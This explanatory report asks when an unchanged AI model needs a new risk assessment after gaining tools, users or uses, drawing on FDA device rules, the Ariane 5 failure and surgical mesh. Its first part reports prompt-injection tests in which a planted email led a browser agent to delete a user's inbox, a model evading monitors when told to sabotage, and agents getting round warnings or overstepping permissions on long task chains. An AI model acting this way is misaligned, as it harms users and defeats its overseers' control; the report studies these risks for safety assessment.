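# When a new use or new tools should trigger reassessment of an unchanged AI model

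## Why the same AI model can need a second assessment

Companies that develop large AI models assess their risks before deciding whether to release them. They test what a model can do, how it behaves and how well the protections around it work. A reassessment is a new assessment, in part or in full, after the company has accepted an earlier one. The usual reason for one is a new model. But a company can also give a model it has already assessed new tools, new users or a new purpose, which may change the risk even though the model is the same.

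Browser assistants are a clear case of the same model needing a second assessment. Suppose a company has assessed a model as a chat assistant, where it answers typed questions in text and nothing further happens until a person acts on the answer. The company then connects the same model to a web browser in which the user is already logged in to an email account, a bank and several shops.

In August 2025, Anthropic offered its assistant Claude as a Chrome browser extension to 1,000 subscribers. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks were prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in material that an AI system reads while doing a task. Without added protections, 23.6% of them succeeded. In one, the testers planted an email that posed as a notice from the user's employer and asked for emails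 to be deleted for security reasons. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. If a chat assistant with no access to an inbox had read the same text, the worst it could have done was write a bad reply.

Anthropic later said that browsing is risky because any page, advertisement or script can carry hostile instructions, and because a browser offers many actions that an attacker can exploit.

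### Models, systems and deployments

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed until someone trains it again. People use the model as part of an AI system, which also includes instructions, tools, safeguards and an interface. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk of a deployment, such as a filter, a monitor or a required human approval. The same model can therefore be part of several AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

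A model's scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software that feeds it information, runs its tool calls and keeps it working on a task. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a harness as the part that manages context, uses tools and coordinates subagents, which are additional copies of the model, or other models, that handle parts of the job.

An affordance is something a deployment lets a model do or reach, such as a tool, a permission, a data source or a longer running time. Developers can grant affordances one by one. When OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, its agent could act on websites where the user had logged in, but it could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) presents these limits as a response to "new risks" from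 access to logged-in sites and browsing history. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* gave 9 August 2026 as the scheduled end of Atlas, with its browsing functions moving into ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

A model change alters the weights, either through new training or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. A deployment change leaves the weights as they were and alters the tools, permissions, users, purpose or scale, which can lower risk as well as raise it. Claude's browser extension has gone through both model and deployment changes. Before the 2025 trial opened, Anthropic improved the system's instructions, blocked some categories of website and began to build and test classifiers, which are programs that look for suspicious patterns. None of these measures changed the weights, and the attack success rate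 fell from 23.6% to 11.2%.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) shows the effect of newer models. On a harder set of attacks and before any additional safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and 3.8% succeeded against the later Opus 5. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5. The release also changed the deployment by letting the extension act without the user's approval of each step. Instead, a classifier compares each action with the user's request.

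Some deployments also change without anyone deciding to change them. An agent that keeps notes between sessions works from different information each week. According to *Context Scaling* (2026), a faulty or poisoned memory can spread errors across sessions, and repeated updates to stored information can shift what the system refuses to do, even though the weights stay fixed. Because these changes are gradual, reviewers have no launch date to prompt a reassessment.

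### What a pre-release assessment contains

Developers usually publish their pre-release results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, is a recent example.

Part of an assessment concerns capability, meaning how much harm someone could do by making full use of the model. Testers try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in many systems with strong defences and turn them into working attacks, and it doesn't need step-by-step human direction to do so.

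OpenAI also tested how Astra behaved when given harmful requests, prompts designed to overcome its refusals, and prompt injections. It tested alignment too, meaning whether the model stays within what its users and developers have authorised. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

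The safeguards need their own tests. OpenAI, for instance, checked whether Astra could evade the monitors that watch its reasoning and actions, and found that it sometimes could when testers told it to commit sabotage. Finally, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for the planned deployment.

These conclusions depend on the deployment to different degrees. A refusal score comes closest to measuring the weights alone, because OpenAI runs those tests without the surrounding safeguards. But Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. A capability result depends on users having no better tools than the testers had. A result for a monitor depends on the monitor seeing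 the same sort of activity in use as in testing.

A model's resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on where it is used. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. In a system that operates a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The second system also had extended thinking switched on, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a buyer who saw only the coding result would have badly misjudged the model's safety in the graphical interface system.

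The launch judgement is the most vulnerable to a new use or new tools, because it combines all these results with a view of who will use the product and for what. No developer can foresee every user and use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as one of the main limits of current testing, because the range of possible uses is too wide for anyone to design tests that anticipate every failure.

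OpenAI reassessed Astra without changing its weights. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after the model's release, the company added a section to its card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, uses connected tools, and follows up on work by email, text message and Slack, often through subagents. OpenAI kept some of its earlier conclusions and retested others.

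| Part of the assessment | What OpenAI did for dots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Kept Astra's levels | High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cyber |
| Prompt injection | New automated attacks and new human testing | No success among 16,600 attack emails sent in bulk; human testers found weak points in the handling of sensitive disclosures and confirmations |
| Respect for warnings | Repeated the test with time budgets from 4 minutes to one year | Astra tried to get round a warning in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs, close to the 17.4% at its maximum reasoning budget |
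| Permissions that change during a task | New test | Passes in 45 of 49 episodes |
| Long chains of tasks | New test | Moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between, 19.7% with ten; no severe breach |
| Blocking of high-risk cyber activity | Compared dots with the Codex harness | 87.5% in dots, 85% in Codex |

Results changed very little on most of the repeated tests, so a good deal of the first assessment carried over. The new information came mainly from tests written for the new way of working. Overstepping roughly doubled when the chain of tasks doubled in length, which a test of single tasks could not have shown. OpenAI noted that similar situations arise in ordinary Codex sessions with several instructions in a row, so the length of the work may matter more than the dots harness. The human testing also led OpenAI to change the rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation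 and then retest selected scenarios.

Carrying over the capability levels is easy to defend for cyber, because Astra was already at the highest level. It is harder to defend for biology, where Astra was rated High, below Critical. On the closest of OpenAI's four tests for Critical, it had scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Subagents and long running times might bring out more capability than the original set-up did, and OpenAI reported no new biology tests in the dots harness.

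### An assumption that held on Ariane 4

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The fault was in its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and whose design and software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that aligns the system before launch. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could quickly restart a countdown interrupted at a late stage. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers left it in. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The engineers had protected four of seven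 such conversions against overflow, but left this one unprotected because they reasoned that the value was physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value became too large for the format. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, running identical software, failed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then processed diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

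The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992 they also decided to leave the real unit out of the full flight simulations, partly because they considered it already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. A ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. The board recommended, among other things, that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

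The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI developers rarely have a limit as precise as the one in the Ariane case. The Ariane engineers could have written their assumption as a single number, and after the accident a simulation with the real trajectory reproduced the failure. For a chat model, the nearest equivalents are looser assumptions, such as that all the text it reads comes from its user, or that a person decides whether to act on its answers. Both stop being true when the model gets a browser and access to the user's accounts.

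### The device principle and the question for AI

US medical-device regulation can require a new application when a device's use changes, even if the device itself does not. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold, which roughly means that it has the same use and is as safe and effective. Regulators look at the device's intended use, which is the general purpose the maker offers it for, and its indications for use, which are the condition it is meant to treat, diagnose or prevent and the patients it is meant for. According to FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, a maker must apply again after a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or after a major change in intended use.

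A medical device may need a new FDA application even if the device itself hasn't changed. The FDA's examples of changes that can have this effect include a new patient population, a move from professional to home use, and longer or more frequent use. Another example is a claim that the device works with an accessory not previously listed, which resembles giving a model a new tool. Minor changes generally need no new review.

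The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly calls for explicit triggers, which are conditions written in advance that require a new assessment when met. Under its proposal, developers would retest the affected parts after a material change in tool use, agent capabilities or the form of release, as well as after changes in training.

OpenAI's releases in September 2026 show why the choice of trigger matters. On 22 September the company added two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its system card. Both were weaker than Astra in cyber tests. A week later it added dots, which had no new weights but could work unattended for long periods with a computer, a browser and a user's connected tools. A rule triggered only by new weights would have required a review of Sol and Luna but not of dots. Full retesting after every deployment change would be slow and, judging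 by how little the results of most repeated dots tests changed, often uninformative. Which deployment changes should reopen an assessment, and when do they matter more for risk than a change of model?

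## How US medical-device rules treat a new use of an existing device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices can go on sale without an application. Most class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need a 510(k), an application that compares the device with one already on sale. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, pose the highest risk and generally need premarket approval, which requires the applicant to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on such a comparison.

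Congress created this system in 1976, and the FDA has been trying for almost as long to define when a change to a device already on sale requires a new application.

### The two tests in the regulation

Section 807.81(a)(3) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR) applies when a manufacturer is about to significantly change the design, components, method of manufacture or intended use of a 510(k) device it already sells. A change is significant if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the device's intended use. The manufacturer cannot legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

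Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if its analysis shows that a change to a device could have a significant effect, even when routine tests turn up nothing unexpected and even when it has a way to reduce the new risk. Improvements count as much as deteriorations, so a manufacturer that alters a device to reduce a known risk will probably have to submit one.

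The intended-use test can apply to an unaltered device. In practice it overlaps with the safety-or-effectiveness test, because the FDA considers that most substantive changes to a device's indications could also significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

Neither test has a numerical threshold, and the FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. The agency issued guidance on the tests in 1997 and replaced it in October 2017. The guidance is not binding, but it explains the agency's reasoning in detail, with flowcharts and dozens of worked examples.

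For code changes, manufacturers use a companion to the general guidance, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which has the same threshold. Every patch or bug fix counts as a design change. A new claim for unchanged software is a labelling change, so the general guidance applies to it. A manufacturer that changes both the code and the claims works through both documents, and will probably have to submit a new 510(k) if either one indicates that it is needed.

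### How the FDA establishes what a device is for

A device's intended use includes its indications for use but is broader than them. For example, one radiofrequency device had a general use, destroying soft tissue in urology, and its maker proposed treating prostate cancer as a specific indication. A manufacturer can change the indications enough to need a new 510(k) without giving the device a new intended use.

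A device's intended use depends on more than the wording of its label. 21 CFR 801.4 (*Meaning of intended uses*, eCFR) defines it as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from advertising, statements by company representatives, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. The definition strictly applies to certain labelling rules, but the FDA's 2017 guidance also refers manufacturers to it on changes of intended use.

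A design change can show that a device has a new use, even if its label stays the same. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company reduces the diameter of its adult urinary catheter below the range the FDA has cleared. The new size does not work in adults but is typical for children, so the catheter is now a paediatric device.

Some companies and trade groups would prefer a narrower test. When the FDA revised 801.4, commenters argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The FDA replied in the Federal Register (2021) that nothing in the statute limits the evidence in this way. It quoted four Supreme Court justices, dissenting in a 2000 tobacco case, who had pointed out that Congress wrote "intended" and not "claimed". The majority in that case left the question open, so the broad reading rests on the statute's wording and history rather than on a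 Supreme Court ruling.

The FDA determines a device's intended use from the proposed labelling when it reviews a 510(k), but it may also consider other evidence when assessing whether a company should have filed one.

### The labelling questions in order

A new use for an unchanged device usually appears as a change in labelling, and the FDA says these changes often pose the hardest questions for manufacturers. A manufacturer first asks whether it is making the change to significantly improve safety or effectiveness. If so, it will probably have to apply. If not, it checks whether the statement of indications for use has changed and, if it has, works through the questions in the table.

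| Question, in order | If yes |
|---|---|
| Does the change turn a single-use device into a reusable one? | New 510(k) likely |
| Does it move the device from prescription to over-the-counter use? | New 510(k) likely |
| Does it only alter the name or make the text clearer? | Note to file |
| Does it describe a new disease, condition or patient population? | New 510(k) likely |
| Does a risk-based assessment find new risks, or significant changes in existing ones? | New 510(k) likely; if no, note to file |

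Adding or removing a contraindication (a stated reason not to use the device) usually requires a new 510(k). If public health urgently requires a new contraindication, the manufacturer can add it immediately and file the 510(k) at the same time. For a change to a warning, or any change that could affect the directions for use, the manufacturer returns to the same five questions.

In one worked example, the maker of a catheter guidewire adds instructions for reaching blood vessels that the label did not previously cover. The patients and diseases are similar, so the answer to the fourth question is no. But the risk assessment finds that these vessels are more twisted and that the wire is significantly more likely to fail in several ways, so the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for the same wire.

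Under these questions, widening a device's use is more likely to require a new application than narrowing it. A move from prescription to over-the-counter use probably requires one, because an untrained person may need quite different directions than a professional would. The reverse move probably doesn't, and a manufacturer usually doesn't have to apply when it drops one of three cleared indications.

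The manufacturer decides whether a patient population is new by comparing the original and proposed patients' demographics, diagnosis, prognosis, other illnesses and potential for complications. Even a small edit to the directions, such as from "use when symptoms occur" to "use once a day", can extend use to people without symptoms and change the device's purpose from treatment to prevention.

The final question covers any change the earlier ones miss, including changes in who uses the device and how, when or where they use it. The manufacturer lists the possible harms and estimates how likely and severe each is. It will probably have to apply if the change creates a hazard whose risk would be unacceptable without protective measures, or if it changes the acceptability level of an existing risk. Loss of effectiveness also counts. In another FDA example, a wrinkle treatment for the area around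 the eyes is no more dangerous on the chest but may work much less well there, so the manufacturer has to apply.

The FDA's illustrations give some idea of where the line falls:

- A move from the operating theatre to a hospital recovery room may not change the risk much, because professionals supervise both. A move from professional use to home use is more likely to do so.
- A bone plate for one long bone may be suitable for another without a new application, but a move from a limb to the skull probably needs one.
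- The more the whole system depends on a newly listed accessory, the stronger the case for applying.

For this assessment, the FDA tells manufacturers to concentrate on risks supported by scientific evidence and to leave hypothetical ones aside. This is awkward for new uses, because there may be little evidence about a use that few people have tried. The guidance offers some protection, since a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of a harm must still consider how severe it would be.

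### Small changes and the last cleared version

A note to file is a written record of a change and the reasons for not submitting a new 510(k). It is enough for changes such as a faithful translation of the instructions or a new precaution that only repeats the need to sterilise the device. The maker of a surgical laser for urinary stones can also use a note to file if it adds detail about the laser's existing stone-breaking settings. If it adds instructions for destroying soft tissue, it needs a new 510(k).

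A note can also be enough when earlier testing covers the change. In one FDA example, a company makes biliary stents, which are tubes that hold a bile duct open. It has already shown that the smallest and largest diameters are the worst cases for safety and effectiveness. The company can add a diameter between those two without a new 510(k), provided routine tests find nothing unexpected. It needs a new 510(k) to add a diameter 2 mm outside the range.

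The FDA does not normally see these notes unless an investigator asks for them, so the system relies heavily on the manufacturer's judgement. The main protection against gradual change is that the manufacturer must compare each changed device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), rather than with the version it was just selling. Suppose a company extends a sensor's recommended wearing time from one day to two, then to four, then to eight, without a new clearance along the way. It must assess the third change as a change from one day to eight, rather than from four to eight. The manufacturer must also assess simultaneous changes separately and together.

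When the total effect crosses the threshold, the manufacturer files a complete new 510(k), because the FDA has no procedure for amending an old one. A shorter version, the Special 510(k), may be available for changes that do not alter the intended use or the basic technology.

### What happens after the manufacturer applies

The FDA then compares the device with a predicate, a legally marketed device that the applicant has chosen. To be substantially equivalent, the two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technology, or differences that raise no new kinds of safety question and leave the new device as safe and effective as the predicate. If a manufacturer uses the earlier version of its own unchanged device as the predicate, the technology is identical, so the decision depends on the use.

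Under the FDA's guidance on substantial equivalence, a new indication creates a new intended use only if the change could affect safety or effectiveness and the agency cannot adequately evaluate it by comparing the device with the predicate. If the comparison is adequate, the FDA can clear the new indication under the old intended use.

A common problem arises when a manufacturer has clearance for a general use and wants to claim a specific one. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) lists seven criteria for judging such claims instead of setting a fixed rule. They include whether the specific use brings new risks, how much it affects public health, how much evidence doctors already have, and whether the device is a tool the doctor uses or is itself the treatment.

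Two decisions on diagnostic ultrasound show how these criteria work. The machine's general use was to examine soft tissue. The FDA accepted a claim that it could distinguish small parts such as tendons and nerves, because this added no significant risk and only described the detail a doctor could see. The FDA rejected a claim that ultrasound could help tell benign from malignant breast lesions, because a false negative could lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy, which is far more dangerous than an error in a general scan.

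When manufacturers proposed using surgical suction devices for body contouring, the FDA also called this a new intended use and required premarket approval. It had cleared the devices for removing fluid and tissue during operations. In body contouring, the suction itself was the treatment, large numbers of healthy people would receive it, and no controlled trial had validated the result.

The consequences of a "not substantially equivalent" finding depend on the reason for it. If the applicant only lacked performance data, it can file another 510(k) with more evidence. If the FDA finds a new intended use, the device automatically falls into class III for that use. The manufacturer must then seek premarket approval or, if the device is eligible, make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place a novel device in a lower class. The FDA has also drafted guidance on when a 510(k) needs clinical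 data. This question matters most when a device is physically the same and only its patients differ.

### New indications for class III devices

A class III device already has its own approval, so the manufacturer files a supplement asking the FDA to extend that approval to a new use. If the new indication needs substantial new clinical data, the manufacturer usually files a panel-track supplement, although an outside panel does not consider every one. The examples in FDA's *Modifications to Devices Subject to Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2008) include several unmodified devices.

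| Unmodified device | New indication | New clinical data | New preclinical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart pump | Permanent support, as well as support while waiting for a transplant | Yes | Reliability test repeated under the new conditions |
| Contact lens | Continuous wear for up to 30 days instead of 7 | Yes | None |
| Heart valve | Mitral as well as aortic position | Yes | None |
| Ventilator | Adults as well as newborns | Yes | None |
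| HIV test | Oral fluid as well as blood | Yes | Limited tests of the new fluid |

Most of the preclinical tests (laboratory, animal and engineering tests) remained valid because the device was the same. The heart pump's reliability test was the exception among the engineering tests. The manufacturer had to repeat it because patients waiting for a transplant might need the pump for weeks or months, whereas the new patients would depend on it for years. Evidence from patients did not carry over as easily as preclinical evidence.

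When a modified device needs both new preclinical and new clinical testing, the manufacturer should expect to file a new application for premarket approval rather than a supplement, because the old evidence no longer supports the changed device.

### Changes agreed in advance, and the rules in 2026

Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing changes they expect to make to a device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without the new application they would otherwise need. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) traces the approach to an earlier discussion paper on changes to machine-learning software.

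Under the U.S. Code, a 510(k) device with such a plan must be safe and effective without the planned changes and remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after them. Since equivalence requires the same intended use, a plan cannot give the device a new intended use. The FDA can also require performance standards, labelling for each stage, and notification if the device does not work as planned. Only the version from before the planned changes can serve as a predicate, so manufacturers cannot build a chain of equivalence from those changes. The FDA has since added the plans to its regulations for both 510(k) and premarket-approval devices.

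Recent reforms have otherwise left the two tests in 807.81(a)(3) in place. A new quality-management regulation, based on an international standard, took effect on 2 February 2026. It governs the records behind a note to file, and the FDA considers its requirements substantially similar to the old ones. The FDA's conforming edits to other device rules on the same date imposed no new requirements.

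Changes for AI devices are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the proposal competency-based. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

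### Why the rule does not stop off-label use

Off-label use means using a device for a purpose outside its cleared or approved labelling. US law protects a doctor's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. Section 807.81 applies to changes a manufacturer makes, not to a doctor's decision to use a device for a different condition. Under section 801.4, a manufacturer's knowledge of off-label use is not enough by itself to give the device a new intended use. If the manufacturer promotes that use, its statements become evidence of a new intended use.

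This arrangement lets doctors respond to individual patients and find new uses before a company has any reason to study them. But a new use can also become routine without an FDA review. The FDA noted in 1998 that manufacturers sometimes request a specific indication after doctors have already adopted the use, because both manufacturers and doctors want it on the label for liability and insurance payments. People also use general-purpose chatbots for health purposes that the makers may never claim, often without a doctor involved.

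The FDA can go further and ban a device that presents an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. Since December 2022 it has also been able to ban a single intended use while leaving the others legal, and a doctor cannot rely on the off-label protection for the banned use. A ban is too drastic for an ordinary case in which nobody yet knows how well a new use works.

### Surgical mesh for prolapse

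Surgeons began using mesh to repair abdominal hernias in the 1950s, and the FDA regulated it as a class II device for reinforcing weak tissue. In the 1970s gynaecologists began cutting hernia mesh to shape to treat pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which organs such as the bladder or womb drop and press into the vagina. They first placed the mesh through the abdomen, but in the 1990s some began placing it through the vagina instead.

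In 2002 the FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for prolapse through the 510(k) process. It found the product substantially equivalent to mesh already on sale and did not require a clinical trial. Manufacturers later sold kits that combined mesh with insertion tools. Ethicon, part of Johnson & Johnson, launched a kit called Prolift in 2005 without filing a new 510(k), because it judged that an earlier clearance for the mesh covered the kit. The FDA learned of this in 2007, while reviewing a later version, and told the company that Prolift needed its own clearance. It cleared the kit in May 2008, after the kit had been on sale for three years.

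In October 2008 the FDA warned doctors that it had received more than 1,000 reports over three years of complications from mesh used to treat prolapse and urinary incontinence, but it described serious complications as rare. It received another 2,874 reports between 2008 and 2010, including 1,503 about prolapse. In July 2011 it changed its assessment and said that serious complications of transvaginal prolapse repair with mesh were not rare. In the studies it reviewed, mesh had worn through the vaginal tissue of about 10% of women within a year, and many of them needed further surgery. The FDA also found no clear evidence that the operation worked better than traditional repair without mesh.

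Adverse-event reports cannot give a complication rate, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported or how many operations took place. The 10% figure is better evidence because it comes from clinical studies, though the studies varied in quality.

In January 2012 the FDA began ordering manufacturers of mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair to study its safety, and many stopped selling it instead. In January 2016 the FDA moved the mesh into class III and gave manufacturers until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval. An advisory panel said in February 2019 that mesh should have to produce better results after three years than repair with the patient's own tissue, with comparable safety. On 16 April 2019 the FDA ordered the two remaining manufacturers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to stop selling the products because they had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.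 Later three-year results showed similar outcomes with and without mesh, but women with mesh also faced complications that only mesh can cause, and the FDA kept its position.

In 2002, the new indication did trigger a new application, but the review that followed was weak because the FDA compared one mesh with another. Patients needed to know whether mesh was better than surgery without it. The agency considered that question in its 2011 review, but manufacturers could keep selling mesh without answering it until the product moved to class III, 14 years after the first clearance. The maker of the heart valve, by contrast, had to supply new clinical data before it could market the valve for a second position in the heart.

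Much of the difference in risk came from the new site and route of insertion. Mesh placed through the abdomen for prolapse had lower complication rates, and the FDA left it in class II. A review based on similarity of material could easily miss this difference, because the material had not changed.

The FDA could have been stricter under its existing rules. Its 1998 criteria already covered new risks and clinical results not measured for the general use, and both applied to prolapse. But there was much less evidence of harm in 2002 than there was later, and surgeons were already using hernia mesh off-label. Refusing clearance would not have stopped them, but it would have kept manufacturers from marketing mesh for prolapse repair before they had trial results.

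## How new tools and permissions change risk when the model stays the same

An AI model can become riskier in a new deployment without changing, just as surgical mesh can when it is placed by a new route. Distinguishing between what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what the deployment lets it do helps explain why.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

This distinction comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The paper defines a system's capabilities as the things it could do and its propensities as its tendency to do one thing rather than another. The system's affordances, by contrast, come from its deployment. A chat model that normally refuses to write abusive text, but writes it when given a cleverly worded prompt, has the capability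 to write such text and a propensity not to.

The framework divides capability into three kinds. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do with any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it can obtain from those it has now. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers on its own can still get the answer if it has a web browser, because it can find an online calculator.

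A new tool leaves a model's absolute capabilities unchanged but expands its contextual and reachable capabilities, so the potential harm can grow even though the weights stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend auditing any proposed change in affordances, including new plug-ins, new scaffolding and wider distribution. The audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and new tests.

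Instructions and reference documents are harder to classify because changing them is a deployment change that can add skills as well as opportunities to use them. Sharkey and colleagues treat these materials as parts of the system, so changing them can change the system's absolute capabilities. For example, a model with no hacking ability of its own may gain some if its instructions include the manual for a hacking tool.

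Capabilities are easier to test than propensities. One success in any setting proves that a capability exists, but a claim about propensity needs a representative sample of settings. Every new tool adds settings that earlier tests did not cover. A developer also cannot infer one from the other. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general ability, as ranked by users of a chat comparison site, with how safely they behaved when given tools. The correlation was only about 0.10, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

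In later work from Apollo, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish an affordance, such as a connection to a bank account, from the permissions that govern it, such as whether the system may send money without asking. They also consider the deployment context, meaning the intended use and the environment. They focus on these factors because policymakers can act on deployments now, while researchers still have a limited understanding of how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of human control.

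### A formula for the change in risk

Expected loss is a simple way to compare these effects. For a model *m*, affordances *a* and users *u*:

R(m, a, u) = Σ (opportunities × chance of harm per opportunity × loss)

The sum covers every harm scenario, such as a fraudulent payment or a deleted inbox. R is the expected loss over a period such as a year, and an opportunity is an occasion when the harm could happen. Each factor can depend on the model, the affordances and the users, so a change of users can alter R even if the model and its tools stay the same.

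In an invented example, an assistant carries out one million tasks a year, and one task in 1,000 exposes it to hostile text containing instructions to make a payment. The model follows those instructions 5% of the time, and each payment costs the user $500. If the assistant can make payments, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.05 × $500, or $25,000 a year. If it can't, the model is just as likely to try to follow the same instructions, but no money moves, so the loss from this scenario is zero.

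A better model that obeys only 2.5% of the time would save $12,500 a year if the assistant has payment access and nothing if it doesn't.

| Expected loss per year (invented) | No payment access | Payment access |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $0 | $25,000 |
| Better model | $0 | $12,500 |

If the company introduces the better model and payment access together, the expected loss rises from zero to $12,500. With 0 for old and 1 for new, that change has three parts:

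- The model effect is R(m₁, a₀) − R(m₀, a₀), the result of changing only the model. Here it is $0.
- The affordance effect is R(m₀, a₁) − R(m₀, a₀), the result of adding only payment access. Here it is $25,000.
- The interaction is R(m₁, a₁) − R(m₁, a₀) − R(m₀, a₁) + R(m₀, a₀), which is whatever the two separate effects leave unexplained. Here it is −$12,500.

The model effect is zero only because the old assistant could not make payments. If it had already been able to make them, the same new model would have had an effect of −$12,500. Anyone who compares model changes with deployment changes therefore has to state which deployment they start from.

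Permissions can matter as much as the model. In the same example, a $50 limit on each payment would cut the old model's expected loss to $2,500, a larger reduction than switching to the better model would bring. This assumes attackers could not get around the limit by requesting several payments.

Companies and users often give better models more access. Anthropic described this pattern in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it fails, and its methods are harder for an ordinary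 user to follow. People also have reason to give it more autonomy and watch it less closely.

Wider use can outweigh better behaviour in the payment example too. If the company trusts the better model with four times as many tasks, the expected loss becomes $50,000, twice the old model's. Anthropic attributed the added risk from Mythos Preview to its greater capabilities and the new uses they allowed, rather than to worse alignment. Anthropic also reported that people used it more autonomously than any earlier model, so both the model and its deployment had changed.

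When a person could cause harm using only information the model writes out, a better model raises the risk more than a new tool does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people a year ask a chat assistant for help with a weapon. The old model's answer leads to an attack in one case in 10,000, and an attack costs $100 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. A more knowledgeable model that raises the chance to one in 1,000 raises the expected loss to $10 million. Giving the old model access to a calendar would leave the expected loss at $1 million.

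For example, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and that without safeguards it could give well-resourced attackers significant help. That risk would exist in a plain chat window, without any added tools.

For many harms, nobody has reliable numbers to put into the formula. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar step-by-step calculation for the risk of losing control of AI agents that work inside the company developing them. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably stop or reverse the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The paper rejects the calculation because there is no established way to divide such an event into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no sufficiently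 mature test of propensity.

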